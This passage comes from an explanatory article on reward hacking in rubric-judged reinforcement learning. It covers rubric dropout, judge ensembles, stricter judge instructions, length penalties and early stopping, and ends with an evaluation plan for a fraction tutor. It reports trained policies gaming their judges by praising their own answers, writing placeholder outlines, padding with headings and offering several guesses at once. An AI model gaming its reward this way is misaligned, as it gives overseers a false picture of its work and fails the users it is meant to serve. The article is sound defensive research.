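| None | 8/12 = 0.67 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Explains why the rule holds | 3/7 = 0.43 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| Works through a concrete example | 5/9 = 0.56 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Asks a question that checks understanding | 8/9 = 0.89 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Is encouraging and easy to scan | 8/11 = 0.73 | 6/11 = 0.55 |

The plain draft wins except when the explanation criterion is dropped, and training then pushes the policy the wrong way for that step. A rubric this short is poorly suited to dropout. The rubrics in the experiment were longer, averaging about 30 criteria for medicine and 27 for science. Dropout also can't correct a judge that is fooled on every criterion, such as the lenient judge, which would give the decorated draft 1.00 in every row.

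All the answers to a prompt must share the same mask. Otherwise, one copy of the plain draft could score 0.43 because its mask left out the explanation criterion, while an identical copy scored 0.89 because its mask left out the question criterion. GRPO would then reinforce one copy and discourage the other. A shared mask keeps the answers comparable, and the total weight of the remaining criteria cancels out when GRPO divides by the spread of scores.

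Before that division, dropout at rate f shrinks an answer's average lead over its group by a factor of 1 − f, whatever the lead consists of. What differs is the noise. If c_k is the part of the lead that comes from criterion k, and each criterion is left out independently, then

variance of the lead = f (1 − f) × sum of c_k².

Suppose two answers each lead by 6 points and f is 0.5, so both leads shrink to 3 on average. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, it is either 6 or 0, with a variance of 9. If it comes from six criteria worth 1 point each, the variance is 1.5. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from an answer that is better in many ways than from one that exploits a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

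They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers to separate questions using separate rubrics. The table shows the reference judge's average scores from step 400 to step 600, after most of the damage had begun.

| Model | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
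|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped most in science with the 8B model, but it did not stop the decline. The model's reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points at the 30 percent rate and 16.4 points at the 50 percent rate. Criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but the reference judge rejected made up 37.3 percent of all criteria without dropout and 29.5 percent at the 50 percent rate.

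Dropout did preserve some of the answers' substance. Late in the science run without dropout, the answers all reached the length limit and were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. At step 600, the reference judge accepted 55.9 percent of comparison criteria with 50 percent dropout, compared with 41.9 percent without it. For criteria requiring examples, the share rose only from 59.5 to 63.4 percent.

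The gains in medicine are less certain. Most settings had only one run, but the 4B medical model with 50 percent dropout had two, which averaged 26.2 and 23.1. The run without dropout averaged 23.2. If other settings vary as much, chance could explain every gain in the medical half of the table. The 8B science gains of 6 to 7 points are larger than the 3.1-point gap between the two medical runs, but each comes from a single run.

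The same problem affects a variant called *block dropout*, which leaves out similar criteria together. Grouping them makes sense because if two criteria both reward headings and each is left out independently half the time, both will be missing only a quarter of the time. Leaving them out as a block raises that to half. The paper reports that block dropout beat ordinary dropout on both subjects at every model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain comes from comparing the later of two runs of each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout won by 1.1 points.

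Dropout is easy to try because it adds no judge calls. In the 8B medical runs, rates of 20 to 50 percent did at least slightly better than no dropout, while a rate of 60 percent did slightly worse. But dropout doesn't repair bad criteria. One medical rubric in the study requires two synonyms for the same injury to appear at least twice each, so a policy that learns to repeat them is following the rubric exactly.

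### Several judges

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several judges or reward models. Suppose a developer uses both the lenient and the careful judge on the fraction lesson. The decorated draft's average score is 0.79, which still beats the plain draft's 0.67. If the developer uses the lower of the two scores instead, the decorated draft gets 0.58 and loses. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues use a similarly cautious rule, which requires all four of a judge's verdicts to be favourable.

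Such rules help less when the judges make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges often did. They also reject more good lessons, because one judge's unfair objection is enough to reject a lesson.

Researchers first tried ensembles on learned reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) reports the benefit stated in its title, while *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, replacing a weak judge with a stronger one also reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

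### Telling the judge to ignore claims of correctness

Sometimes a judge can recognise a trick but hasn't been told to look for it. *OPD Before RL* describes a policy that learned to praise its own answers to science questions. Before reinforcement learning, it had imitated answers by a larger model that was given the rubric and told to maximise the score. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the policy replied that the derivation was complete, that the answer was "at least 7000 words long" and that it met the rubric's criteria. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the reply full marks.

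By step 600, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2 percent of this policy's responses. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, and told it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. A program then removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer.

| Scoring of the same 4,096 responses | Average score |
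|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.830 |
| New instructions | 0.422 |
| New instructions and the check on quotations | 0.404 |

Nearly all of this large drop came from the new instructions, with no change of model, so the judge could already tell a claim from a derivation. In the fraction lesson, the instructions would stop the judge from giving credit for a sentence such as "This lesson explains the rule completely", but they might not stop it from accepting "we flip it and multiply", which it could quote as the reason. The quotation check only confirms that there is some text to quote, and the judge still has to decide whether that text explains anything.

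The researchers used the new instructions to regrade answers and to compare finished models, but never as a training reward. A policy trained against the stricter judge might have learned to write real derivations, or it might have found another trick. A separate run suggests the second outcome is a real risk. In that run, the researchers asked the larger model for complete answers and did not tell it to maximise the score. During reinforcement learning, it began to write outlines of answers, with lines like "Discuss the performance implications", and these could also earn full marks. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

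The study also changed the training before reinforcement learning. In this training, a second policy wrote its own answers, and the larger model, which was given the rubric, supplied probabilities for each next word. After reinforcement learning, the keyword search flagged only 1.7 percent of the second policy's responses, and regrading lowered the policy's average score only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. But only flagged responses were regraded, and the search looked for claims like the first policy's, so it could have missed a different trick.

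### Patching one feature at a time

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A judge scored each prediction on how similar it was in meaning to the person's real reply and how much of that reply's information it contained. The scores rose throughout training, but the predicted replies became long and overly polite, repeated details of the conversation and asked needless questions. Some offered several possible replies in parentheses, which raised the chance that one of them would match.

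The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward term based on length, but the length term "introduced other hacks". They don't describe these hacks or say how serious they were. The revision loop for the fraction lesson suggests how this could happen. When the model was told to shorten the lesson, it cut the explanation, and the lenient judge's score stayed the same. A length penalty could likewise remove some of the teaching along with the padding.

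Length terms can help, as one did for Chang and colleagues' mathematics tutor. But a penalty for one feature leaves the judge's other errors in place, and training still rewards the policy for exploiting them. A developer who adds a length term should therefore check both that the old habit has gone and that no new ones have appeared in the answers.

Gandhi and colleagues got better results by removing the judge. They trained the model to make the person's real reply more probable and rewarded its private reasoning only if the reasoning helped. Two people then compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which were which.

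| Training | Average log-probability of the real reply | Share of comparisons won against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The first column of results favours the models trained on real replies, because they learned to predict such replies. The judge-trained models never won in the blind comparison, which is a more independent test. The developer of an AI tutor could also train it on real teachers' replies, but the model would learn to sound like those teachers, whether or not their pupils had learned much.

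### When to stop, and whom to ask

A penalty for drifting from the starting model adds almost no overhead, but both the dialogue model and the self-praising science policy learned to hack the reward despite one. Their penalties were very small, so these cases don't show that a stronger one would fail. But a stronger penalty would also restrict useful changes, and in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did no better than stopping training early.

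Early stopping, which has a reputation as a crude fix, would have preserved more of the reference score than dropout did in the 8B science runs for *Rubric Dropout*. The score peaked near step 200 in both runs, at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with 50 percent dropout. By step 600, it had fallen to about 46 without dropout and about 53 with it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have avoided a loss of about 21.5 points, while using dropout and continuing to step 600 raised the final score by about 7.

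To stop training at the right time, the developer needs a measure other than the training judge's score, such as the score from a judge in another model family that wasn't used in training. That judge's absolute scores may be unreliable, as the certificate checks showed, but the direction in which they change is more informative. If it always scores 10 points too low, for example, that bias can't explain why its scores fall while the training judge's rise. Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap takes even less compute, though it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

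Picking the checkpoint with the best reference score also selects for the reference judge's errors. Choosing among thirty checkpoints exerts only slight pressure compared with hundreds of training steps. The pressure grows if the developer repeats the process over many runs, so a final check should use people or questions that were not involved in the choice.

### An evaluation plan for the fraction tutor

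Suppose a developer wants to train a model to explain fractions and has a few teachers to help. Training lasts 600 steps, each with 64 requests from pupils and 16 lessons per request, so the training judge scores 614,400 lessons. If scoring each lesson takes 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, the total cost is about $250 at the prices *Rubric Dropout* gives for GPT-4o-mini and about $5,500 at its prices for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The developer therefore trains with the cheaper judge and uses the more expensive one for checks.

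The hours in the plan assume three minutes to read a lesson, four to compare a pair and five to mark a pupil's test.

| Part of the plan | Failure it would catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, two teachers and the training judge apply the rubric to the same 40 lessons | Vague criteria, and a judge that is too lenient | 4 teacher-hours |
| A model writes 30 bad lessons that meet every criterion, and a teacher reads them | Missing criteria and loopholes | 1.5 teacher-hours |
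| The judge scores 100 lessons in three versions: unchanged, without headings and praise, and without the explanation | A judge that responds to format more than content | Under $1 |
| During training, a program checks the arithmetic in worked examples | Wrong answers in a convincing lesson | About a day of programming |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 200 lessons on unseen requests at the start and every 20 steps | Errors that only the training judge makes, and training that has gone on too long | About $56 |
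| A teacher reads 50 lessons from the chosen checkpoint | New habits that nobody thought to search for | 2.5 teacher-hours |
| Three teachers compare 100 pairs of lessons, from before and after training, without knowing which is which | Errors that both judges share | 20 teacher-hours |
| Pupils take a test without help four weeks after the lesson | Lessons that teachers like but pupils don't learn from | 350 pupils, about 29 hours of marking and at least a month |

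The first two parts could change the rubric, so they have to come before the expensive ones. In the example, the teachers would probably notice that the lenient judge gives credit for "we flip it and multiply", and the bad lessons might include the false claim that division always makes numbers bigger. The test with three versions applies the idea behind the Evaluator Stress Test. If a judge fails it, the developer should fix the judge before training.

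During training, the developer plots both judges' scores and keeps the checkpoint where Sonnet's score peaks. A single dip could be noise, so it is better to wait for several lower scores in a row before stopping. This check would have caught the decline in the *Rubric Dropout* runs. It would probably miss a lesson that both judges overrate, which the teachers' blind comparison is meant to catch. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the share of lessons preferred is about 10 percentage points, so the comparison can detect a large decline but not a slight one.

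Up to this point, the checks cost about 28 teacher-hours and less than $60 in judge calls. The test with pupils is a much bigger commitment. The developer randomly gives each pupil a lesson from either the starting model or the trained one. Four weeks later, the pupils solve new division problems on their own and explain why the rule works, and a teacher marks the papers without knowing which lesson each pupil had. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs about

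2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² pupils.

That is about 175 per group for a difference of 0.3, and nearly 400 for a difference of 0.2. A single short lesson may well have a smaller effect than either. The developer would then need to test a longer course or accept an inconclusive result.

The developer should decide before training what each result would mean. If the teachers prefer the starting model's lessons, the developer should not give the trained model to pupils, even if both judges score it higher. If the teachers prefer the trained model but its pupils do no better four weeks later, the developer has no evidence that it teaches more effectively. Each later version will need new test questions, because developers who have seen the old ones could fit the lessons to them, as Carrell and West suspect some of the Air Force professors did with their calculus exam.
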